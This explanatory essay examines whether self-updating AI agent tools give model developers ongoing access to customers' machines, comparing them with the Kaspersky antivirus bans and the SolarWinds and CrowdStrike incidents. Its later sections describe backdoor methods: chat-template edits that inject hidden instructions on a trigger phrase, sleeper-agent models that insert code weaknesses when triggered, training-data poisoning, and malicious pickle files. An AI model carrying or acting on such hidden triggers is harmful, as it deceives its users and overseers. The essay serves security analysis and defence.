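# Do AI agent tools give model developers the ongoing access that downloaded weights do not?

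## What is ongoing access, and why do downloaded weights seem to end it?

Ongoing access is a supplier's continuing ability to change what its product does on a customer's machine, or to receive data from it. Phones, browsers and office programs all give their makers some of this access, because they download and install their own updates. Antivirus programs give their makers a lot, which is why several governments came to treat Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, as a security risk. Some AI developers publish a model as files that anyone can download, and they cannot alter a downloaded copy, so these models seemed to offer customers a way to avoid ongoing access. But people who use these models for work often run them through an agent tool, a separate program that carries out the model's proposed actions on a computer and often updates itself.

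The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the model's files on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). If a firm copies the files onto a server in its own building, disconnects that server from the internet and runs the model there, nothing Moonshot does afterwards affects that copy.

Suppose that on Wednesday 2 September the firm's software engineers install Kimi Code, Moonshot's own coding tool, on their internet-connected laptops and point it at the server downstairs. The version Moonshot published that day blocked dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders or shutting down the machine, when the tool ran in fully autonomous mode. On Friday Moonshot published a version that no longer blocked them (Moonshot AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The tool installs new versions automatically unless someone turns that off (Moonshot AI, *Configuration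 files*). So the limits on what the agent could do to a laptop changed without anyone at the firm having to agree, even though the model on the server stayed the same.

Moonshot listed both changes publicly, and the block lasted only two days. The example matters because Moonshot made the changes through an ordinary route.

### Why a file of numbers looks safe

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. To run the model, a computer converts the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and produces a likely next piece of text. It repeats this to build a reply. A model has "open weights" if its developer has published them. "Frozen weights" are a downloaded copy, which stays the same until its holder replaces it.

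A weight file contains no timer and no network connection. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, says in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it's going to compromise you." He also thinks a model on a company's own machines will not send data to China by itself. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, contrasts weights with a network switch from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. The holder of a weight file can copy it, run it anywhere and keep it forever, and the vendor loses control over it when it ships.

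Weights can still carry risks that someone trained into them before release, but those risks are fixed at download. The developer cannot change them later in response to a war or a court order.

### One request, step by step

A model on its own only produces text. To do work on a computer, it needs a harness, the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its commands and returns the results. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, describes the harness as what allows an agent to make sense of its surroundings, call on tools and carry on with practical jobs.

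The clearest public account of how one works comes from OpenAI, whose engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through the company's Codex tool. A user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness doesn't send that sentence by itself. It first assembles a much longer prompt, which contains roughly the following:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before anything the user asks (in Codex these ship inside the program, with different text for different models);
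- a list of tools that the model may call, each with a description and the format of its inputs;
- a note on permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command;
- any standing preferences of the user's own, and a note of the current folder;
- the request itself.

The harness sends all this to whichever server runs the model. The address is a setting, so the server may belong to OpenAI or be in the next room. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) to print the contents of the README. The file is not opened until the harness runs the command on the user's machine. The harness then adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to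 the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

In this loop, the weights only turn a prompt into a proposal. The harness supplies the instructions, runs the commands, and determines which tools exist and where the data goes. Whoever can change the harness can therefore change what the agent does without touching the weights. For example, on 18 September 2026, Moonshot AI removed a rule from Kimi Code's system prompt that had forbidden all file access outside the user's working folder, so the same weights would now get different instructions about which files were off limits.

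The model and the tool need not come from the same company. Codex can work with any model behind a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), and Kimi Code has settings for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The firm in the example chose Moonshot's tool but could have chosen another.

Most harnesses also accept additions. A plugin is an add-on package that gives the harness new commands, instructions or tools. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code* describes plugins as packages that bundle skills, and since 30 July 2026 a Kimi Code plugin can also add its own text to the system prompt. A tool server is a separate program, on the same machine or a remote one, that offers tools to the agent, usually over a shared standard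 called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so each tool server has to enforce its own limits. Bolin also notes that a tool server can change its list of tools during a conversation. Each addition may have a different supplier, so one agent can give ongoing access to several companies at once.

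### Four powers that make up ongoing access

People who argue about "backdoors" in foreign software tend to run several abilities together. It helps to pull them apart, because a product can give its supplier one and withhold the rest. Four of them will serve as the test from here on:

1. the power to change the product's behaviour after the customer has adopted it;
2. the power to make such a change for chosen customers only;
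3. the power to act on the customer's machine with high privileges;
4. the power to receive data back.

Frozen weights on a disconnected server give their developer none of these. A self-updating harness plainly gives the power to change behaviour, and this has little to do with nationality. Alibaba's Qwen Code checks for updates and installs them at startup by default, as Qwen documents. Anthropic, an American developer, has Claude Code check at startup and periodically while it runs; the new version installs in the background and takes effect the next time the user opens the program. (That holds for Anthropic's own installer. Copies from Homebrew or a Linux package manager wait for a manual upgrade by default.)

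Agent tools are also updated so often that few customers will read every change before running it, though in principle they could. Moonshot put out eleven releases of Kimi Code in September 2026. Claude Code went from version 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 in the first five days of June, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Some changes affect what happens to a user's material. One weekly Qwen update, for example, switched on by default a feature that extracts memories from conversations in the background.

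People overlook selective change, though it may be the most worrying of the four powers. If every customer receives the same file, one suspicious researcher can find a malicious change and warn the rest. If the change goes only to a single ministry, outside researchers have no copy of it to inspect. Selective changes to open weights are easier to detect, since any two holders can compare their copies. A harness can be harder to check, because its supplier may be able to identify customers by account or network address and serve them different settings. Suppliers do vary settings by customer for ordinary reasons. On 9 September Moonshot raised the default amount of reasoning for "eligible users", and its changelog gives no criteria for eligibility. This is far from a targeted attack, but it shows that two users of the same product may run it with different defaults. Anthropic's choice between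 a "latest" and a delayed "stable" release channel is different because the customer chooses.

A coding tool needs privileges to be useful. Moonshot AI advertises that Kimi Code can read and edit code, run shell commands and fetch web pages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a tool opens shells, rewrites files and makes network connections under the identity of the person who runs it. Antivirus software has more privileges than this, because it typically works at a deeper level of the operating system than ordinary programs can reach. Claude Code, for example, doesn't need administrator rights to install on Windows. But a software engineer's ordinary account can usually reach the company's source code and often the credentials for its servers, so the difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds.

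Kimi Code starts in a mode that asks permission before acting. But the permission prompt is part of the harness, so the supplier can change it in the next update, just as Moonshot changed the block on dangerous commands. A harness update can't change a limit that the operating system or the network enforces from outside.

Data can flow back to the developer by two paths. One is the prompts, which contain file contents and command output and go to whoever runs the model. A firm that runs the model itself keeps them in-house. The other path is telemetry, meaning reports that a program sends to its maker about how people use it. Kimi Code sends telemetry, which Moonshot describes as anonymous, unless the user turns it off, and Qwen Code collects usage statistics by default. These settings are separate from the choice of model, so a firm that keeps its prompts on its own server may still be sending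 usage reports to the developer.

A developer can also stop supplying its models, which requires no hidden code. It can close accounts, block a country or keep its next model to itself. Claude Code requires an account with Anthropic or with a cloud company that resells Anthropic's models, so the supplier can end the service at any time. Frozen weights are much less vulnerable because nobody can recall them, though they become outdated. Sharma thinks the real leverage lies in withholding new models, because countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on future releases. She concedes that this dependence is shallow for now, since a ministry can switch to an American model next quarter. Withdrawal stays outside the four-part test because it calls for different remedies. Inspecting an update may catch a malicious change, but it doesn't help a customer whose supplier has ended the service.

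### Who might use the channel

The developer is the obvious candidate, and usually the only one customers think about. It controls the releases and has commercial reasons to collect data or steer users towards its own services, but it also has a reputation to lose.

A government with legal power over the developer poses a different kind of threat, because the developer's good intentions offer little protection against it. The company may object to a government order and fight it in court, but if it loses, the update the government ordered goes out through the usual channel under the usual name. The supplier's home country therefore matters, whether it is China or the United States.

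An attacker who breaks into the systems that build or distribute the software can send out a hijacked release, a malicious version that reaches customers through the supplier's real distribution route. This requires neither the developer's consent nor a legal order. For this risk, the country of origin matters less than how well the supplier guards its systems.

Technical safeguards work much better against some of these three parties than others. Anthropic, for example, publishes a cryptographically signed list of checksums for its releases, which customers can use to confirm that a file came from the company. This protects against an intruder who has taken over a download server but lacks the signing key. It doesn't protect against an intruder who has the key, or a government that orders Anthropic to sign. A valid signature is evidence of who released the file, but not of their reasons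 for releasing it.

### Capability is not evidence of use

All of this concerns what a supplier could do. Moonshot's update system lets it replace a program on a laptop in Ohio, but that gives no reason to believe that Moonshot has misused the system or wants to. Even behavior that looks suspicious may have an ordinary explanation. Until a fix on 4 September 2026, Kimi Code ignored one of its own switches for disabling telemetry when users ran it in a non-interactive mode. A hostile developer might do that on purpose, but any developer might do it by accident, and Moonshot listed it among that week's bug fixes.

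One reason to care about capability is that covert use leaves little evidence by design, so a customer who waits for proof may not get it until after the damage. Governments have acted on this reasoning before. Sharma notes that no case of a Huawei backdoor exploited for state espionage has been publicly confirmed, yet Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. The public record doesn't settle whether this was prudent or a very expensive response to something that never happened.

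One objection is that this argument from capability also applies to ordinary software. Browsers, code editors and operating systems update themselves too, and a firm that banned every program whose maker could change it would have very few programs left. This seems right, so the argument can't rest on the existence of an update channel alone. It depends on how much of the four powers an agent tool gives its supplier compared with the software customers already accept, and how much of that customers can take back without losing the tool.

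## Why did governments treat antivirus updates as a risk?

Antivirus software is a useful comparison for agent tools because governments have already had to decide whether to accept its updates from a foreign supplier. The United States ordered Kaspersky's products off federal computers in 2017 and barred them from the entire American market in 2024. Officials based their case mainly on what the software could do and who could give Kaspersky orders, and they did not publicly present a proven case of the company attacking a customer.

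### Why antivirus software needs so much access

An antivirus program has to check a file before the file can do any damage, so it must be able to interrupt every other program on the computer. It also has to survive malware that tries to switch it off. For these reasons, antivirus products usually run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can see and control everything on the machine. From there the software can stop a virus from opening a user's documents, but it could also read the documents itself or install another program, probably without the user noticing.

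The updates are just as hard to do without. Antivirus programs recognise much malware by signatures, which are patterns researchers have found in malicious files. Criminals produce new malware every day, so the supplier keeps sending new signatures and sometimes replaces parts of the program itself. Few customers could inspect all this before installing it, and waiting a month to be sure an update is safe would leave the computer exposed to that month's new malware.

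Suppliers also want copies of suspicious files, since they can't write a signature for something they have never seen. Kaspersky explains in *A shield of trust*, a July 2024 defence of its practices, that it gathers malicious and suspicious files from customers' machines to train its detection algorithms, using a system called the Kaspersky Security Network. But the supplier decides what counts as suspicious. A signature is a pattern to search for, and it can match the words "top secret" in the same way as the code of a virus. Someone who controls the signatures could therefore use an ordinary malware scan to search millions of computers for documents and collect the matches.

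### The first ban and the evidence for it

In May 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six US intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky's software on their own computers, and all six said no. In September the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive (CISA, *BOD 17-01*) that gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Congress then passed a broader ban on federal use, which took effect in October 2018. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court ruling on the ban, recounts these events.

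Jeanette Manfra, a DHS official, explained the directive to Congress by saying that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence and that Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help or intercept its traffic. She added that all antivirus software has broad access to the systems it protects. Tatel compared an attacker who exploits that access to a thief with a security guard's stolen master key.

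Governments saw a risk even if Kaspersky was honest. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) argued that Russia could exploit the software "with or without the company's cooperation". In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised users to replace Kaspersky's products. It reasoned that a Russian manufacturer might attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or that someone might use its systems to attack them without its knowledge.

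The evidence that Kaspersky's software had been misused was much weaker than the argument that it could be. Fortune (2017) reported that Manfra told a House subcommittee in November 2017 that DHS did "not currently have conclusive evidence" that anyone had breached a network through the software. Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) reported that she also said the investigation was far from complete. Her statement didn't clear Kaspersky, but the government had ordered the software's removal before it could show that the software had caused any harm.

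An episode reported in autumn 2017 came closer to proof. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products*, news outlets reported that Russian hackers had gone through Kaspersky's program to reach the computer of someone who worked under contract for the National Security Agency (NSA), and had taken secret files from it. The reports relied on unnamed sources. Kaspersky said instead that in 2014 its program had detected NSA hacking tools on a home computer and uploaded them as suspected malware, which is what the product should do with unknown hacking tools. The company said that its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, had the files deleted when an analyst realised what they were, and that it had shared them with nobody.

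In both versions, including Kaspersky's own, a routine feature carried secret American files from a private computer to the Russian company. The versions differ on what happened next, and outsiders have no good way to resolve the dispute because the technical evidence that might do so isn't public.

Tatel's court upheld the federal ban in November 2018 without deciding whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Kaspersky had argued that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. Tatel answered that removing a risk is not a punishment, and that Congress didn't have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm. He thought the probability of a compromise was "not insignificant" and the potential damage large. He also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and that everyone else could still buy it, which remained true until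 the Commerce Department banned its sale in the US six years later.

### What the Commerce Department argued in 2024

In August 2021, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's American business. Nearly three years later, Commerce published its reasons for banning the company's software in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). The ban was the first under a legal authority that covers information technology from countries the United States has designated as foreign adversaries, so in principle it could also be used against an agent tool from one of those countries.

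The Commerce Department based its decision on whether Kaspersky's products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States", not on how well they caught viruses. A product could protect each customer very well and still be a national risk if a foreign government could use all the copies for its own purposes.

The US Commerce Department concluded that Russia could use Kaspersky to access information on American devices or to insert malware through signature and program updates. It based this on Russia's jurisdiction over the company. Kaspersky designs and develops much of its software in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lives there. Russian law obliges the company to assist the FSB, the country's domestic security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute this.

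Commerce was also concerned about data collection. It pointed out that the threat indicators behind the Kaspersky Security Network are proprietary and can change daily, and that Kaspersky could use them to search for sensitive information. The company's licence agreements listed device identifiers, location information and other data that Commerce thought could eventually identify a person. One service for finding lost devices could operate the device's camera. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data they couldn't attribute to an individual. Commerce was not persuaded, because this protection rested on internal policies that the company's leaders could change at any time.

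Commerce also worried that Kaspersky might install software or, more unusually, hold back updates. Suppose a new kind of malware appears on Monday and Kaspersky sends the signature to everyone except one power company. The company's antivirus program still runs and reports no problems, but it misses that malware. An inspector would find no malicious code in the program, because the attack consists of withholding the signature. By contrast, the company would notice if Kaspersky openly ended the service.

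Kaspersky could help an attacker without changing its own product. Its researchers find weaknesses in other companies' software before the public knows about them, and its program can identify which machines run that software. Commerce argued that a list of vulnerable machines would by itself be valuable to Russian hackers. This seems to be one of the stronger parts of the case, because checking Kaspersky's updates would not address it.

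The last concern was that some companies resell Kaspersky's software inside their own products under another name, so a buyer may run it without knowing. The 2017 directive expressly excluded Kaspersky code in other companies' products, but the 2024 ban covered it.

### What the ban stopped, and when

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for its antivirus or cybersecurity products. From 29 September, it could no longer send signatures or program updates to copies already installed, or operate the Kaspersky Security Network on American systems. Resale of its software and integration into other products also had to stop on that date.

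Cutting off updates to installed copies is a drastic step because it makes a security product less effective. But a ban on sales alone would have left Kaspersky with access to every existing customer. In *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security urged people to switch quickly, though those who kept the software faced no legal penalty.

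That month, shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky's program removed itself from many American customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV, an antivirus product from a different company. Kaspersky had emailed customers to say that UltraAV would take over their protection, but some said they hadn't known it would install itself until the unfamiliar program appeared. Kaspersky presumably meant to keep them protected, but it had used its update rights to replace its product with another company's.

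The Commerce Department still allowed Kaspersky to sell purely informational threat reports, training and consulting. These products come from the same company under the same Russian laws, but they give it no access to customers' computers. The department was therefore regulating the combination of Russian jurisdiction and access to customers' computers.

On the day of the announcement, the government also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, accusing them of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", and the announcement gave no details of the cooperation. The listing is therefore not public proof, but it does show that the government claimed to have grounds for more than a theoretical concern.

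### Kaspersky's offer

Kaspersky has consistently denied the accusations. In response to the determination, Kaspersky (2024) said that it does nothing to threaten American security and that Commerce had based its decision on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate. The company had also spent seven years trying to let outsiders check whether it could be trusted.

In October 2017, Kaspersky began its Global Transparency Initiative. It promised independent reviews of its source code (the human-readable text of its programs), updates and detection rules, and planned centres in Asia, Europe and the United States by 2020. Meyer (2017) noted in Fortune that such inspections are not unusual, since Microsoft also lets governments examine its code for backdoors. The US Commerce Department acknowledged that Kaspersky had moved the processing and storage of North American customers' threat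 data to Switzerland. According to Kaspersky (2022), a Big Four accounting firm it hired confirmed in a 2022 audit that security controls protected its signature releases against unauthorised changes.

These measures reduce some risks. An audit of unauthorised changes helps against an intruder or a rogue employee but, like a signed release, it offers little protection against a change that the FSB has ordered the management to make. A source-code review doesn't cover updates released after it. Moving data to Zurich helps only to the extent that people in Moscow can't log in to the Swiss servers.

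Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department an arrangement in which an outside reviewer, reporting to a local regulator, would examine updates before they reached customers and block any that looked dangerous. The reviewer could sign each approved update so that Kaspersky couldn't alter it afterwards. The reviewer would also get a copy of the system that turns source code into the finished program, to confirm that the program customers received matched the code under review. Data would stay in the customer's country or a close ally's, with limits on access by employees elsewhere.

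Commerce rejected all of Kaspersky's proposals. It wrote that changes to American staff and operations did little while employees in Russia could still reach the technical systems. It also found that the proposals did not adequately address withheld signatures, the misuse of kernel access, or weaknesses that engineers might design into the source code, most of which they wrote outside the United States. Kaspersky complained that Commerce had "simply ignored" its proposal. Commerce wrote that it had considered the measures individually and together, but it put the detailed analysis in a confidential appendix to protect business information.

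Based on the public arguments, Commerce was right that a reviewer who can block bad updates can't stop Kaspersky from withholding needed ones. A competent reviewer can also miss a subtle weakness in a large program. It is less clear that these gaps justified a total ban. A regulator could, for example, have required the reviewer to send every signature to all customers at once, which would have made selective withholding much harder. That system might have been slow and expensive, and Russia could still have demanded whatever Kaspersky knew about its customers' machines. Commerce may have had good reasons to think it unworkable, but readers outside the government can't check them.

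### An accident and an intrusion

The Kaspersky dispute does not settle how much damage an update channel can do in practice. Two American companies unintentionally provided better evidence.

CrowdStrike, based in Texas, sells a security program called Falcon that runs partly in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the day before the first Kaspersky deadline, it sent customers a small file with new instructions for detecting attacks. The file referred to twenty-one input values, but the program supplied only twenty. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list of inputs, and because it was running in the kernel, the error crashed the whole operating system. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of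 the world's total. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

This accident shows how quickly a single file can disable machines around the world, and that withdrawing the file doesn't repair them. Nobody intended it, so it isn't evidence about malicious suppliers. Even customers who had chosen to delay updates by staying a version or two behind the newest Falcon program received the faulty file, because that setting didn't apply to the detection files.

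CrowdStrike then began releasing such files in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. Not all antivirus suppliers do this. According to Kaspersky, *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security*, a study published by the Austrian chamber of commerce WKO, found that only eight antivirus suppliers supported staged updates and only six let customers inspect virus definitions.

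SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. They added their own code before the company signed the finished program, so customers received an altered release with a valid signature. Attackers have since tried the same method with AI coding tools.

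SolarWinds sent out the affected versions of its software between March and June 2020, and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them. On each network, the hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the network's name to the attackers, who decided whether to go further. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the customers who might have received the code.

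The Orion case weakens the argument that a malicious update is easier to catch when every customer gets the same file. Thousands of organisations had the same malicious release, including some with excellent security teams, but the public learned of it only in December, more than eight months after the first one went out. FireEye, a security company, found it while investigating a break-in to its own network. The attackers used the code against only a small share of the organisations that received it, which kept suspicious activity rare.

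Russian intelligence got into American government networks through an American company's updates well over a year after Kaspersky's products were removed from those networks. A policy based only on the supplier's nationality would not have prevented this.

### Antivirus on the four-part test

Antivirus suppliers have nearly as much power as a supplier can have to change how a product behaves after installation. They send changes constantly, customers rarely see them beforehand, and some reach machines whose owners have asked for delays. The software also has kernel access, which gives suppliers an equally strong power to act with high privileges.

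Antivirus software is also designed to send data back to the supplier, although customers have some control over this. Kaspersky offers a version of its network that runs inside a company's own infrastructure, and it lets customers of at least one business product switch off its cloud-based checks.

Selective change is the power with the least public evidence. An antivirus supplier can usually tell its customers apart, and Commerce described how Kaspersky might withhold signatures from some of them, but it cited no case of Kaspersky doing so. The SolarWinds attack shows that selective use of an update is practical, although the attackers chose their victims after delivery. Antivirus therefore also rates high on this power, but with less certainty.

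Customers can take back part of this access by restricting what the program uploads, and still use it with somewhat weaker protection. Refusing updates does much more harm, because an antivirus program without information about new malware soon becomes too ineffective to justify running in the kernel.

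## Does running downloaded weights leave their developer any way in?

Unlike antivirus software, a downloaded model works as well without updates as it did at first, although it has no information about later events. A firm can therefore cut off contact with the developer and lose fairly little, at least until better models appear. The developer has no way in if the firm took only a file of numbers in a modern format and runs it offline with someone else's software. But many models come with extra parts, some of which are programs.

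### What a weight file contains

Published weights are usually in the safetensors format. It came from Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, and the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default on that site. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header lists each table of numbers in the model by name, with the type of number, the table's dimensions, and the positions where its data start and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves.

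For example, a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of 16-bit numbers takes up 2,097,152 bytes. If it is the first table, its header entry lists 0 as the start and 2,097,152 as the end. The loading program copies those bytes into memory and treats them as 1,024 rows. The format has no way to name a function or request a command, so the loader has nothing to run. The header may include notes, but only as plain text.

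A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do harm. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but notes that nobody can prove there are no flaws. The audit itself, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), did list such a flaw in a tool for converting older model files, presumably because the tool has to open the old file first. The library's small size helps. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for one alternative.

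Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a file in the older format, pickle, is a list of instructions that the programming language Python carries out to rebuild whatever someone saved. Some instructions fetch a function by name, and others run it. An attacker can therefore publish a "model" that runs a shell command as soon as somebody opens it.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, often next to a safetensors version of the same model. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, now by default blocks pickle files that call functions outside a short approved list. But of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, the researchers found that 15.4% contained a model PyTorch would block under this restriction. Some libraries turn the restriction off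 so that their models will load.

Opening a pickle file once could be enough to give someone ongoing access. The file itself stays the same after download, just like a safetensors file, but the code it runs can install another program, which can contact its author for new instructions whenever the machine is online.

A firm can confirm that its copy of the weights hasn't changed by computing a checksum. A function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a string of 64 characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The firm computes the checksum when it downloads the model, stores it where an intruder can't edit it, and later computes it again to see whether the two match. Two firms can also compare checksums to learn whether they received identical weights. A match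 doesn't show that the file was harmless when it was downloaded.

### Code that comes with the model

The weights don't specify the calculations that use them, which are called the model's architecture. Standard software already includes the common architectures, but a developer who invents a new one often publishes Python code for it in the repository, the online folder that holds the weights.

The Transformers library, Hugging Face's popular software for loading models, runs this code only if the user turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same rights on the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model*, counted 36,697 repositories with such code among the 2,107,935 on Hugging Face (1.74%). These include some prominent models, and the paper's worked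 example is DeepSeek-R1.

The developer can also change the bundled code after a customer has started using it. A user who requests a repository without specifying a revision gets the newest one. Suppose a firm tests a model on Monday, the developer edits the Python file on Tuesday, and the firm sets up a second server on Wednesday. The second server runs code that nobody at the firm has tested, even if the weights are identical. The developer therefore has an update channel, although the firm may think it has only downloaded a model.

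The remedy is to pin the revision, which means specifying its unique identifier when loading the model. Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises users of custom code to do this in case the code has since changed. Pinning also protects against hijacked accounts. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who steals a trusted maintainer's login and adds malicious code to a popular repository, where people are more willing to run it because of the maintainer's reputation. None of the five model-sharing platforms they studied fully isolated such code from the rest of the machine.

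Asking the user's permission is an imperfect safeguard too. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a repository run code without the user's permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, one flaw arose because the library checked a repository and then downloaded it in a separate step. Someone who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download could get unchecked code onto the machine. Hugging Face had released a fix on 1 May. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states that this timing flaw didn't affect anyone who had pinned a revision or loaded the model from a local folder.

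### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a model reads, with markers showing which parts came from the user. It runs on every request. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the effect of editing only the chat template. They added fewer than ten lines that checked for a chosen phrase in the user's latest message. When it appeared, the template placed hidden instructions before everything else, including the system prompt. Across eighteen models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, but without it the models did as well as before. The altered templates also took over agents' use of tools in two sets of tests and passed Hugging Face's automated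 security scans.

The attacker in this experiment is someone who republishes a model, which seems a more likely threat than the original developer. Developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions. The original developer could plant the same lines, but a template is readable text and so a worse hiding place than billions of numbers. A template inside a GGUF file is also as fixed as the weights, since the file's checksum covers both.

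Templates are supposed to produce only text, but that limit depends on the software that runs them. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw in one such program, llama-cpp-python, that let a template run commands on the machine. Isolating the template from the rest of the system fixes that flaw, but doesn't stop a template from inserting instructions for the model.

### New software for a new architecture

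Even a model without bundled code needs an inference program, which reads the weights and performs the calculations. If the architecture is new, the firm may have to install a newer version of that program. That update can include code that the model's developer wrote to support its own model.

The channel is much narrower than the one antivirus updates provide, though. The firm installs the new version when it adopts the model and can keep that version for as long as it keeps the weights. The supplier is also often a different organisation from the developer, which spreads the firm's trust across both but doesn't remove the need for it.

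A recent flaw in Transformers shows how an upgrade can weaken a safeguard while the model stays the same. Before version 4.57.0, the library asked for permission before fetching a certain kind of bundled Python file. That version reversed the steps, so the file reached the user's disk even if the user then refused. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the problem in September 2026, and Hugging Face corrected it in version 5.17.0. Refusing still stopped the code from running, and Hugging Face rated the flaw low in severity, disputing a much higher government score. The company's lower rating looks justified, but a firm that had upgraded the library to run a new model would have received the flaw with the upgrade.

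### Using the developer's servers instead

Large models need expensive hardware, so many customers of "open" models never download them and instead send their requests to the developer's servers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, including background material and often the earlier conversation.

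A hosted model has none of the protections of frozen weights. The developer can replace the model behind the same name, or give one account a different version, and the customer has no file to check. The developer can't access the customer's machine directly, but if the customer's harness runs whatever commands the model proposes, the developer has a lot of influence over what happens there.

Fedasiuk argues that customers of Chinese services are in effect putting their documents in a database open to the Chinese government, because Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work. The law gives the government a way to demand the data, but he offers no example of the government demanding requests that customers sent to a model. A customer who wants the same model without this exposure can rent it from a cloud company outside China, which then gains the same powers over the model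 and the data that the Chinese service had.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A developer could also train a model to behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training against examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, which made the hidden behaviour harder to find.

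Hubinger's team had full control of the training when it planted the behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training data. They trained models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Fedasiuk cites this work as evidence that open models may carry backdoors nobody can find.

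The 250-document result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to sabotage code convincingly. A developer could use many more documents, though, because it chooses all the training data. The more worrying implication is that an honest developer could publish a model that had learned a trigger a stranger planted on the web.

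Gradient Flow reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no sign of a backdoor specific to its country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can't try every possible input, so a clean result can't rule out a backdoor.

Hidden behaviour is a real risk, but it gives a developer far less control than an update channel does. The developer has to choose the behaviour and its trigger before release, and can't fix a trigger that fails. If one laboratory finds the trigger, anyone else with a copy of the same weights can confirm it, and the developer can't withdraw the evidence.

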